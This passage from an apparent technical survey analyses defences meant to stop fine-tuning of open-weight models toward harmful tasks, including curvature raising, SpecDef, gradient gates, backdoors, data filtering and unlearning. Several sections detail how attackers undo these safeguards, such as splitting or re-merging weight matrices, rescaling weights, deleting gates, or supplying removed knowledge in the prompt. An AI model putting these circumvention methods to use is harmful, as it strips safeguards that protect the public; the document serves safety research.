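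This works only because the two sets of inputs vary in different directions. Zheng and colleagues point out that if the directions line up perfectly, in order of strength, no extractor can fully achieve both aims. The formulas imply a stricter limit for dual-use tasks. The Hessians depend on the inputs but not the answers, so two tasks with the same inputs have the same $\kappa$ whatever the extractor does. The biography experiment by Henderson and colleagues, for instance, used the same texts for identifying professions and inferring gender. Their defence did separate the two tasks, but it used a nonlinear network, which the theory doesn't cover.

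Zheng and colleagues immunize a model by adding two terms to the training objective. One raises $\kappa$ for the harmful task, and the other lowers it for the permitted task. They prove that, under mild conditions, a small enough step along the gradient of either term changes $\kappa$ in the intended direction. They report that the method works on ResNet and ViT, two common kinds of deep image classifier, though the theory doesn't extend to them.

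Even for a linear model, a high $\kappa$ only hinders an attacker who runs gradient descent on the features as supplied. In the example, multiplying the first feature by 10 restores the original inputs. The attacker could also skip gradient descent, since a linear model with squared error has an exact solution that can be computed directly. $K_H$ also describes data that the attacker chooses, so a defender who has raised $\kappa$ for one sample of harmful inputs has no guarantee about another sample that varies in different directions.

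### High loss on flat ground

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* makes the objection that a slowly falling upper bound doesn't imply slow training. On its analysis, a high $\kappa$ is necessary for training to be slow but not sufficient, because an attacker can still make rapid progress if the harmful loss has a large gradient near the released weights. The paper therefore derives a bound in the direction that defenders need. Let $\mathcal{L}^*$ be the lowest possible harmful loss. For a strongly convex loss and a low enough learning rate, the bound has the form

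$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_t) - \mathcal{L}^* \ge \left(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^{t}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*\big) - G_t$$

where $G_t$ is a weighted sum of the squared lengths of the gradients that the attacker meets along the way. A similar bound, with the exponent $3t$, applies at higher learning rates. Both bounds guarantee more remaining loss when $\kappa$ is high and the gradients are small. The defender therefore wants a plateau, a region where the harmful loss is high but nearly flat.

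A simpler calculation shows why the gradient matters. On a convex loss, a step with learning rate $\eta$ and gradient $g$ lowers the loss by at most $\eta\|g\|^2$. The gradient also can't get longer from one step to the next as long as $\eta$ stays below $2/\sigma_{\max}$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is now the highest curvature anywhere. An attacker who has to lower the loss by $\Delta$ therefore needs at least

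$$t \ge \frac{\Delta}{\eta\,\|g_0\|^2} > \frac{\Delta\,\sigma_{\max}}{2\,\|g_0\|^2}$$

steps, where $g_0$ is the gradient at the released weights. Suppose $\Delta = 2$ and $\sigma_{\max} = 10{,}000$. If $g_0$ has length 10, the attacker needs at least 100 steps. If it has length 0.1, the attacker needs at least a million. This is a genuine certificate, for the family of plain gradient descent on a convex loss with a learning rate below the limit.

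Language models do not have convex losses, and without convexity the gradient can grow as soon as training leaves the plateau. Suppose the developer releases the earlier model, which has an output of $a \times b$ and a target of 1, with weights $a = b = 0.01$, where the loss is nearly flat. At a learning rate of 0.5, each step at first multiplies both weights by almost 1.5, and the gradient grows with them. The attack succeeds in lowering the loss to 0.005 after 13 steps, whereas the formula would give a minimum of 4,950.

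*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* proposes a defence, BECON, that creates a plateau by simulating a single harmful step of fixed length and penalising any fall in the harmful loss. The penalty applies close to the released weights, so it doesn't directly control the loss farther along the attacker's path. BECON also tries to raise $\kappa$. The full Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so BECON estimates the largest and smallest curvatures from the gradients of a few small batches of harmful data, and trains the model to lengthen the longest gradient and shorten the shortest. These gradients reflect curvature in only a few directions, so a high ratio between the longest and shortest doesn't establish a high $\kappa$ for the whole model. The theorem motivates BECON's design, but the evidence that BECON works is experimental.

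### Raising curvature without changing the output

A developer can also raise curvature without any training. The two-weight model fits its target perfectly at $a = b = 1$, and also at $a = 1{,}000$ and $b = 0.001$. At any perfect fit, its Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest singular value of this matrix is $a^2 + b^2$, and the other is zero. Moving from the first pair of weights to the second leaves the output unchanged but raises the largest curvature from 2 to about a million.

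This slows training if other weights also have to move. Suppose the attacker must raise a third weight, $c$, from 0 to at least 0.9, and its part of the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(c-1)^2$. With $a = b = 1$, the attacker can use a learning rate of 0.5 and finish in 4 steps. With the second pair, any learning rate above two millionths makes small errors in $a \times b$ grow at every step. At a learning rate of one millionth, $c$ takes about 2.3 million steps to reach 0.9.

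The attacker can cancel the delay by dividing $a$ by 1,000 and multiplying $b$ by 1,000. High curvature also doesn't always cause a delay. If the task is to change the output from 1 to 2, the steep version of the model needs only one step at a learning rate of one millionth, which moves $b$ from 0.001 to 0.002.

In the paper that compared ten earlier methods, Rosati and colleagues apply the same idea to large networks with a defence called SpecDef. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are the stretching factors. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few matrices by a factor $\alpha$. It inserts a layer beside each matrix to shrink the signal back, so the model's outputs stay almost the same. Modifying ten layers of a model with 20 billion parameters takes less than 15 seconds.

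To prove that this raises curvature, Rosati and colleagues show that parts of a network's Hessian are products of the form $ABC$, in which $B$ is a weight matrix. The top singular value of the Hessian is then at least

$$c_1\, c_2\, s_A\, s_B\, s_C$$

where $s_B$ is the largest singular value of $B$, and $s_A$ and $s_C$ can be any singular values of $A$ and $C$. The factors $c_1$ and $c_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and measure how well the directions that the matrices stretch are aligned. Multiplying $s_B$ by a large number therefore raises the guaranteed minimum curvature, unless the alignment is so poor that $c_1$ or $c_2$ is close to zero. In that case the developer may have to modify more layers.

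The inference from high curvature to slow training is less secure. Rosati and colleagues rely on classical results about how many training steps are enough to reach a given loss, and that number grows with curvature. Like the bound with $\kappa$, these results are guarantees for the attacker, who may need fewer steps. The best of them can't be improved for this class of loss as a whole, because some losses in the class are that slow, but the loss for a particular restricted task may not be one of them.

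SpecDef therefore also depends on a practical limit, the lowest learning rate at which an optimiser's updates are large enough to have any effect. It is meant to raise the curvature so far that training diverges at every learning rate above this limit. Developers have to find the limit by experiment, and it may change with the optimiser and the arithmetic precision, both of which the attacker chooses.

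In tests of SpecDef on Llama-3.1-8B with a multiplier of 10,000, every relearning run collapsed almost immediately at all five learning rates, meaning that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. Before any attack, even a multiplier of a billion changed scores on general benchmarks by no more than a point. SpecDef also reduced the nudity count in the image-generator test to zero, though a collapsed generator would also score zero. So SpecDef mostly makes ordinary fine-tuning destroy the model, as in self-destructing models, rather than slowing the fine-tuning down.

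Optimisers that take curvature into account did not overcome SpecDef in tests. Training with Muon, the most successful of the three tested on Llama, still collapsed in every run at a multiplier of 100,000. Newton's method, which uses the full Hessian, also failed in a separate test on a small network. That failure is only weak evidence for SpecDef, because Newton's method scored about 62% both before and after SpecDef was applied.

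Smaller multipliers could speed up the attack, much as in the two-weight model. The undefended gpt-oss-20b took 580 steps to reach the target at the lowest learning rate. With a multiplier of 1,000, the attack stopped after an average of 16 steps with an average score above the target, though perplexity had doubled in at least one of the three runs. Rosati and colleagues explain that larger gradients accelerate training until the steps become large enough to make it diverge. A developer who sets the multiplier too low could make the model easier to attack.

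SpecDef also blocks every kind of fine-tuning, so it fails the trainability condition. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future work could make the effect selective by matching particular kinds of data to particular singular values. The linear theory suggests that selectivity will be hardest to achieve when harmful and permitted data vary in the same directions.

### What the limit theorems rule out

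Rosati and colleagues also prove two theorems about the limits of their approach. The first concerns changes that leave a model's outputs the same but can raise its curvature without limit. A network's curvature depends on its inputs, weights and activation functions (simple nonlinear functions between layers). The theorem assumes that the inputs have a maximum size and that neither the activation functions nor their first two derivatives amplify anything much. Under these assumptions, only the weight matrices can raise curvature without limit.

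The second theorem shows that an attacker can undo such a change by adding layers. If a network has $n$ layers and the largest singular value among them is $M$, the attacker can reduce that value to $M^{1/k}$ by adding at most $(k-1)n$ linear layers. To do this, the attacker splits each matrix into a product of $k$ matrices, each with a largest singular value of at most $M^{1/k}$. If $M$ is a million, splitting each matrix into two reduces it to 1,000, and splitting each into six reduces it to 10. If the developer squares $M$, the attacker only has to double $k$ to reach the same value as before.

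In the two-weight model, splitting both weights of the steep version into $k$ equal factors reduces the top curvature from a million to about $k \times 10^{6/k}$, which is 2,000 for $k = 2$ and 300 for $k = 3$. Splitting only the large weight would leave it at a million, because the loss is steepest in the direction of the small weight. The attacker therefore cannot lower the curvature just by lowering the largest singular value, and has to split the compensating layers too.

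When Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B, adding one layer was enough to undo a multiplier of $10^5$, and adding three was enough to undo one of $10^9$. They also tested this overhead on all the layers of SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small language model.

| SpecDef multiplier | Parameters needed to undo it, relative to the defended model |
|---|---|
| $10^5$ | About 4 times |
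| $10^6$ | About 6 times |
| $10^7$ | About 10 times |

The theorem predicts that the number of factors grows with the logarithm of the multiplier, so it should rise by 40% from the first row to the last. The measured increase was 150%. Rosati and colleagues observe that even moderate stretching compounds when it occurs in many layers, which may explain the difference. Three measurements on one small model aren't enough to establish the rate of growth for larger models or multipliers.

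The attack increased memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, but the time per step rose only from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. SpecDef doubles the size of the model, and the attack then multiplies it by 10. Even if the cost per step rose in proportion, to 20 times the one cent assumed earlier, a ten-step attack on a model with 8 billion parameters would cost $2 instead of $0.10. Memory may be a bigger obstacle, since the enlarged model would have about 160 billion parameters.

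An attacker who recognises SpecDef can avoid even this overhead. Rosati and colleagues concede that the attacker could multiply each altered layer by its compensating layer, which restores the original matrix and makes the model smaller. They did not try to hide the pairs because the general attack would work on a hidden version too. The overhead they measured is therefore for an attack that doesn't need to know where the changes are, while the easiest attack on SpecDef itself has almost none.

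### How far "any method" follows

Rosati and colleagues conclude that any open-weight safety method that works by maximising convergence time on harmful tasks is vulnerable to this attack, but the theorems support a narrower conclusion.

A defender may not need unlimited curvature. If a thousandfold delay would be enough, a theorem about unlimited control doesn't rule out getting that delay from something other than the weights. The assumptions allow activation functions to amplify signals slightly, and a factor of 1.1 per layer compounds to about 14,000 over 100 layers. Such a defence might not work, but the proof doesn't exclude it.

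Training can also be slow without high curvature. Rosati and colleagues consider trapping the attacker in a bad local minimum or placing the released weights far from any harmful solution. They reject both because earlier research suggests that bad minima are rare and hard to find, and that pretrained weights are already close to solutions for most tasks. These are good reasons for pessimism, but they don't prove that either approach must fail. The lock with 40 switches described earlier gives the attacker no direction to follow, and it has no high curvature for the attacker to reduce.

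The first theorem also covers only changes that preserve the model's outputs. A defence such as TAR changes what the model does on restricted text, and splitting matrices doesn't reverse that, though it can remove the part of the delay that comes from steepness. An attacker could also rescale a model whose developer filtered its pretraining data. In either case, the attacker still has to teach the model whatever it doesn't know.

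Finally, Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions might not hold if a defender chooses a "very exotic architecture." They do establish that a developer can't rely on inflated weight matrices to stop an attacker who understands the method. They consider SpecDef useful mainly against accidental loss of safeguards.

### Making the gradient vanish

If the gradient is exactly zero, training can't begin, whatever the curvature. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that for any neural network, there is another of similar size that gives the same outputs but that gradient descent leaves unchanged, for any loss. They were concerned that a company training a model for a client could hide a backdoor in it, a mechanism that lets the company control the model's decisions. The theorem shows that a little further training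 by the client may fail to disrupt the backdoor.

Such a network has an infinite recovery time against gradient descent, which is the strongest certificate possible. It is also a counterexample to the broad reading of "any method", because it doesn't depend on high curvature. But the certificate covers only a very narrow family of attacks. For example, a model might store a weight as 3.2 but round it to 3 before using it. A tiny change to the stored number doesn't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes the weight. An attacker can delete the rounding, store 3 instead, and train normally. Goldwasser and colleagues did not claim to protect against someone who rebuilds the network. A client who suspects nothing has no reason to rebuild it, but someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model does.

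A network that can't learn anything is also of no use to honest developers who want to adapt it. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to block only the gradients from harmful examples. They insert a fixed layer after the last main layer of a language model. If $h$ is the row of numbers that represents a piece of text at that point, the new layer's output is

$$O(h) = (hWh^\top)\,h$$

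The defender chooses the matrix $W$ so that $hW = 0$ for a set of harmful examples. Every term in the layer's derivative contains $hW$ or $hW^\top$, so no gradient from these examples reaches the earlier layers. A second fixed layer, the inverse adapter, reverses the first layer's distortion so that the model's answers stay the same.

The two layers can't, by mathematics alone, both preserve an input and slow fine-tuning on it. If $hW$ is zero, the first layer outputs zero and the adapter can't recover $h$. If $hW is small but nonzero, the adapter can recover $h$, but then the two layers together return their input unchanged, so their combined derivative is 1. For example, in one dimension with $W = 1$, the first layer cubes its input and the adapter takes the cube root. At $h = 0.01$, the first layer's derivative is 0.0003 and the adapter's is about 3,333, so their product is 1.

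In practice, Huang and colleagues use a gate that sets the gradient to zero when the ratio $\|hW\|/\|h\|$ is below a threshold. The gate is part of the training procedure, so someone who controls the training software could omit it. Their threat model excludes this case. They assume that the provider releases most of the weights but protects the safety layers, and that attackers do not delete, bypass, replace or separately retrain the protected part.

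Within those limits, the defence held in all six tests, which used two models and three sets of harmful examples. For instance, fine-tuning on one set raised the attack success rate of an undefended Llama-3.1-8B from 1% to 74%, while the defended model stayed at 1%. But Huang and colleagues had set the threshold to block every example in the defender's harmful collection, which included the attacker's training data. The attack trained only layers before the gate, and because the gate blocked every example, those layers received no gradient from the harmful data. The unchanged success rate therefore followed from the design. The tests confirm that the gate works as intended, but they don't measure how well it would handle harmful data the defender had never seen.

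Blocking all the harmful examples could also block harmless ones. Every safe example got through on two of the three datasets, but on the hardest dataset only 79% got through for Qwen3-14B and 69% for Llama-3.1-8B. Huang and colleagues also found that when a few unfamiliar harmful examples got past the gate, large enough updates from them could breach it. A larger collection of harmful examples may leave no suitable $W$, because their representations can cover every direction.

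The guarantee therefore depends on keeping the protected layers in place. Huang and colleagues suggest encrypting them, or fusing them with neighbouring computations so that removing the layers would require retraining. They discuss fusion in theory but don't claim to have validated a version ready for release.

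## The case for removing the knowledge instead of guarding it

Meta-learned defences, traps and raised curvature all leave the dangerous capability in the model and try to make it harder to reach. Other researchers accept the pessimistic argument's first premise, that a model must contain any capability it uses, and conclude that developers should release models that never had the dangerous capability. An attacker would then have to teach the model the subject instead of just removing its refusals.

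Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge before or after pretraining. Filtering takes documents about the restricted subject out of the pretraining data, so the model is never trained on them. Unlearning starts with a model that was trained on them and trains it further until its outputs no longer show what it learned. Filtering is slow to correct, since a developer who finds a gap in the filter may have to pretrain the model again. Unlearning takes much less compute, but the knowledge may still be in the model after it stops appearing in the outputs.

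### Models that never read the papers

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the unfiltered data and the others on versions without documents on dual-use biology, such as papers on modifying viruses. They chose material that is fairly harmless in itself but close enough to hazardous knowledge to stand in for it.

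The filter started from a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on the restricted subject. The strong version discarded every document that contained at least two of them, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a test that included ordinary web pages, the list flagged 98% of the documents it should have, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The weak version used the same list in the main stage. In the final stage, it passed flagged documents to a small classifier, which restored many of them, so the filter discarded only 5% of that stage's documents. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

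Scores on WMDP's biosecurity questions can overstate what a model knows, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 405 of the 1,273 questions because three other models had all answered them correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a second test, in which they showed the model one answer at a time and compared the probabilities it assigned. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

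| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biosecurity, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the first test, the filtered models kept half or more of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, though some of this may be skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. On the second, they did about as well as guessing. General ability hardly changed. Most of the weak filter's apparent gain comes from a single reading comprehension test, so removing the knowledge probably didn't cause it.

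O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of papers that the filter had excluded, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best existing post-training defences could. They concede that this is still not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two processors, which would cost roughly $100 at the $3 an hour assumed earlier, and it used one token for every 1,800 in pretraining.

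They think good data may be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and collecting truly hazardous material would presumably be harder. Nobody knows how much of that effort an attacker could skip and still succeed.

The 10,000-step figure comes from four runs at one learning rate, so a faster attack may exist. In the comparison of ten earlier methods, the model with filtered pretraining data resisted fine-tuning for only 126 steps. The two results differ by a factor of about 80, so a developer who quoted only one would mislead readers about what filtering achieves.

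### Finer filters and active suppression

Discarding whole documents is crude because a single document can contain both dangerous and useful text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their largest model had only 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show hazardous abilities, so they tried to keep models from learning medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology.

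Before any attack, the largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Filtering slightly reduced performance on biology but not on other subjects.

The gains against fine-tuning were much smaller. Rathi and Radford measured how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. They compared the filtered models with one treated with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representations of restricted text toward a random direction. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as the RMU model, while the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much. So a model can be thousands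 of times worse at a subject, measured in compute, and still be only moderately slower to learn it.

Another worry about filtering is that a model without dangerous knowledge won't recognise dangerous questions and so can't learn to refuse them. Rathi and Radford found this partly true of document filtering. After training to refuse medical questions, the document-filtered model refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. The token-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more harmless ones. Rathi and Radford suggest that the token-filtered model had learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar, which is easier than telling safe from unsafe.

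Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter out medical documents and also train the model against some of them. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that raises its loss on the removed text. Because this happens throughout pretraining, the model builds its other abilities while these steps keep pushing it away from medicine. The next table gives results for models with about one billion parameters. The middle column shows how much higher each model's loss on correct answers to medical questions was than an unfiltered model's. The last column shows how much medical text each model had to train on to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model.

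| Method | Extra loss on medical questions before attack | Fine-tuning text needed |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by 20 and barely reduced general performance, though it did somewhat more damage to performance in biology. This factor grew with model size, from 3 in the smallest model. The trend would be the most encouraging in this literature if it continued, but it has been tested only on models of up to a billion parameters and on a single harmless subject.

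Glarou and Jaggi call the amounts of fine-tuning small. Under the earlier assumptions about processor speed and price, training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes about half a minute and costs three cents. Matching the unfiltered model is also easier on these tests than on the biosecurity questions. A model learns to predict medical papers partly by picking up their style and vocabulary, so it may match the unfiltered model on this measure without knowing as much medicine.

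### Knowledge removed or only hidden

If unlearning erased knowledge, an unlearned model should behave under attack much like a model that never had it. This is hard to test by fine-tuning on restricted data, because a model that answers questions about viruses after training on papers about viruses may have recovered old knowledge or learned it for the first time.

Training on unrelated text avoids this problem. O'Brien and colleagues used it to test circuit breaking, a method that trains a model to scramble its own internal processing of restricted text. Before any fine-tuning, circuit breaking suppressed the biosecurity knowledge about as well as filtering did. The researchers then fine-tuned both kinds of model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the restricted biology. The circuit-broken model quickly regained its knowledge, but the filtered models did not improve. Since the articles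 could hardly have taught the missing virology, circuit breaking must have left most of it in the weights.

The results for RMU support the same conclusion. Rathi and Radford found that the unlearned model started with a much higher loss on medical text than the filtered models, but fine-tuning removed most of this gap almost at once. In the table above, the model with RMU shows the least knowledge of the four before the attack, yet attacking it takes only 1.5 times as much text as attacking the model with filtering alone. The model with suppression shows slightly more knowledge, but attacking it takes 14 times as much text as attacking the model with RMU.

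In a smaller test, Glarou and Jaggi let ordinary training and suppression share the optimiser's running averages of past gradients. The extra loss on medical text before the attack rose from 0.47 to 10.99, but nearly all of the increase disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning, and the attack needed about as much fine-tuning in total as it did without sharing. A developer who judged suppression by how badly the released model did on medical text would have chosen the version with shared averages, which also did far more damage to the model's performance on biology.

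This fits the wrapper account of fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that unlearning can only hide knowledge. The tests cover two methods, and a deeper one might leave less of the knowledge in the model. In the BERT-Tiny experiment by Rosati and colleagues, the scrubbed models took longer to recover the task than a pretrained model took to learn it for the first time, which complicates the comparison with a model that never had the knowledge.

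In that experiment, Rosati and colleagues also estimated how much information about the task remained in the model by training a simple classifier to read the right answer off its last layer. The classifier extracted 0.457 nats from the model that knew the task (a nat is a unit of information, and a fair coin toss contains about 0.69), 0.115 from the scrubbed model, and 0.140 from a network with random weights. By this measure the knowledge was gone, yet the scrubbed model still recovered the task far faster than the random network learned it. A simple classifier can miss information that a better one would find, but the result raises the possibility that even perfect removal would not make recovery slow.

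### Why a guarantee seemed possible

Perfect removal would be attractive if it came with a guarantee, and a neighbouring field has one. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about people without exposing any individual. A procedure $M$ meets it if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record, and any set $S$ of possible results,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

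When $\varepsilon$ is small, the published result would have been almost as likely without that person's data, so it reveals very little about them. The guarantee also holds after any later processing. An analyst can combine, sort or train on the published figures with any present or future method without learning more about the individual from them, because processing a result adds no information about the data behind it. Defenders of open weights would benefit from a similar guarantee, since it wouldn't depend on listing the possible attacks.

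Information theory has a similar rule. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. If $D_H$ is the restricted data and $\theta$ the released weights, then for any program $g$ that works on the weights alone,

$$I(D_H; g(\theta)) \le I(D_H; \theta)$$

If a filter removes all of $D_H$ and the rest of the training data is independent of $D_H$, the right-hand side is zero. Someone who has only the weights can then learn nothing about the removed documents, whatever method they use and however much compute they have.

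This rule doesn't cover fine-tuning, because the attacked model, $\mathcal{A}(\theta, D_{\text{new}})$, depends on the attacker's own data $D_{\text{new}}$ as well as the weights $\theta$. If the attacker collects fresh papers on the same subject, the final weights may still reveal nothing about the particular papers that the developer removed. The promise then holds, but the new papers still teach the model the subject, which was the attacker's aim. Similarly, differential privacy can conceal a person's medical record in published statistics, but it can't protect the record if an analyst obtains it from another source.

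### No information and one training step

A model with no information about the restricted task doesn't necessarily take a long time to learn it, even though the attacker has to supply everything. Rosati and colleagues prove this with an example small enough to work by hand.

Let the input $X$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the restricted task be to output the same number, so $Y = X$. The model's output is $Z = aX$, and the developer releases it with $a = 0$. The output is then 0 for every input, so nobody can infer anything about the right answer from it, and $I(Y;Z) = 0$. Since $X^2 = 1$, the loss on any example is

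$$\tfrac{1}{2}(aX - X)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

The gradient is $a - 1$, which is $-1$ at release. One step with a learning rate of 1 gives

$$a = 0 - 1 \times (-1) = 1$$

and the loss is zero. A certificate that depends only on mutual information has to give the same number of steps to every model with zero information. This model is one of them, so the certificate can't promise more than a single step.

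The example also covers filtering. Suppose the model has a second weight for a permitted task, and the developer trains only that weight, on harmless data. The first weight stays at 0 because the training data doesn't include the restricted task. The weights therefore contain no information about the restricted data, but fine-tuning still recovers the restricted task in one step.

The model learns so quickly because the input already contains the answer, and the model only has to pass it through. Something similar could happen in a language model that has read no restricted papers but has learned enough general biology to use them. The attacker's data would then only have to connect abilities the model had already built through permitted work.

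The amount of information a model's weights retain about a restricted task doesn't determine how easily an attacker can retrain the model on it. If the output is $abX$, the weights hold zero information about the task at both $a=0, b=1$ and $a=0, b=0$. Gradient descent recovers the task from the first setting in one step but never moves from the second, where both gradients are zero (although an attacker could nudge the weights off zero). A model can also retain all the information and give the attacker almost no head start. Suppose a one-weight model trains on a single restricted example, whose label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and then on ten harmless examples that each halve the weight. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight ends at about $0.0005\,Y$. Its sign still reveals the label with certainty, but the attacker starts from a loss of 0.4995, compared with 0.5 for a model that never saw the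 example.

The results for suppression during pretraining are at least consistent with this. The suppressed model trained on the removed medical text in reverse, so its weights presumably contain more information about that text than the weights of a model that only had its data filtered. It still took 20 times as much fine-tuning.

Rosati and colleagues also built 14 versions of a classifier on top of a small language model. All had identical outputs, which revealed nothing about the right answers. At a fixed learning rate, some versions recovered the task after a single update and others hadn't after 500. The only difference was the scale of a hidden layer, and in all but one version an attacker could cancel its effect by changing the learning rate. (In the exception, the scale was zero.)

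### Rescaling the filtered models

The theorem implies that removing information guarantees nothing by itself, but filtering might still slow attacks in practice. To test this, Rosati and colleagues rescaled the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*, much as an attacker could rescale the two-weight model. A language model computes how strongly one word influences another by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Multiplying the weights for one set by a constant and dividing the weights for the other by the same constant leaves every output unchanged.

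They fine-tuned each model on 1,173 of the biosecurity questions for 293 updates and kept another 100 questions for testing. The table gives averages over three runs, except in the last column, which gives medians.

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on test questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
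| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

After rescaling, the filtered model did as well on the training questions as the unfiltered one. The unfiltered model had been trained on all the restricted material, yet rescaling it in the opposite direction made it look more resistant than the filtered model. Rosati and colleagues say that the apparent resistance in *Deep Ignorance* is an artifact of how the weights represent the model, and that filtering may have little or no effect after correcting for this.

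The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. It used three runs, one short training budget and plain gradient descent, and optimisers that adjust the step size for each weight may respond differently to rescaling. It also didn't repeat the original attack, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained on 305 million tokens of research papers. This attack trained on about a thousand quiz questions, and a model can score well on those by memorising them, or by learning patterns that make the quiz easy to game, without learning much biology.

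The rescaled filtered model still scored six points below the unfiltered one on the test questions. With only 100 test questions and three runs, that gap could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence for filtering. The matching scores on training questions are no stronger evidence against it.

The comparison is also uneven, because Rosati and colleagues tried to speed up only the filtered model. If rescaling can also speed up the unfiltered model, the advantage of filtering might return. The experiment still shows that a gap between two models under one attack can depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, which is reason enough to repeat the *Deep Ignorance* tests with rescaling included.

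In their discussion, Rosati and colleagues take the milder position that the result limits what removal alone can certify. They say that filtering and unlearning may still slow attacks. A guarantee would need further assumptions limiting how much progress the attacker can make at each step.

### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models can use information they read in a prompt, even if it was never in their training data. If a developer removes a piece of knowledge, a user can type it back in, with a recovery time of zero updates. The argument applies even to exact unlearning, which leaves a model indistinguishable from one that never saw the data, and therefore to perfect filtering as well.

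They distinguish basic concepts, which they call axioms, from the concepts a model can build out of them, which they call theorems. In their example, a tiger is a cat that is big and striped, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Even if a developer perfectly erases the concept of a tiger, the model still knows what a cat is, and it still needs "big" and "striped" to reason about zebras. A user can therefore define a tiger in one sentence, and the model can reason about tigers again. Erasing "striped" would prevent this, but the model could then no longer reason about zebras.

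*UnUnlearning* argues this but doesn't test it. O'Brien and colleagues tested it on their filtered models, with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. When the relevant abstract was in the prompt, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking helped because it interfered with the model's ability to use such text. Combining circuit breaking with filtering therefore covered a weakness of each method, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning when the abstract was also supplied.

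How much this matters depends on what knowledge the model lacks. An isolated fact fits easily into a prompt, but the user has to have it already. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the dangerous passage with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model adds little. Filtering is more useful against a user who doesn't know which facts are needed, or who needs more of them than a prompt can hold. It is probably most useful for knowledge scattered over many specialised papers, because a model trained on all of them could combine information that such a user would not find.

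A missing skill would be much harder for a user to supply than a missing fact, because a paragraph of description can't give a model the ability to reason about chemistry. But a skill is also much harder to leave out. Facts about a particular virus occur in a small share of documents, while a model learns to reason, plan and write code from much of its training data, and permitted work depends on these abilities. In the tiger example from *UnUnlearning*, skills are closer to the stripes, a concept used to describe the tiger, than to the tiger itself.

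O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from few documents and fails for general tendencies, such as toxic language or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They examined models that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. Casper and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from a wider review. They add that filtering has seemed to work for whole scientific domains but not for some narrower topics, and that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. They leave open whether filtering can limit harmful abilities closely tied to useful ones, such as those in computer security, where attackers and defenders need to find the same flaws.

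## What an attacker could still do if the weights revealed nothing

A developer who has to release a model with a dual-use skill, such as finding security flaws, can't filter the skill out but might try to hide it. Ideally, anyone could run the model, but an attacker who studied its weights would learn nothing from them and so would have nothing to fine-tune.

No defence in the weights can do better than this ideal. Someone who holds a model can always use it without examining its weights, so a defence can't take away what an attacker gets from use alone unless it also makes the model less useful.

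### Hiding a program from the person who runs it

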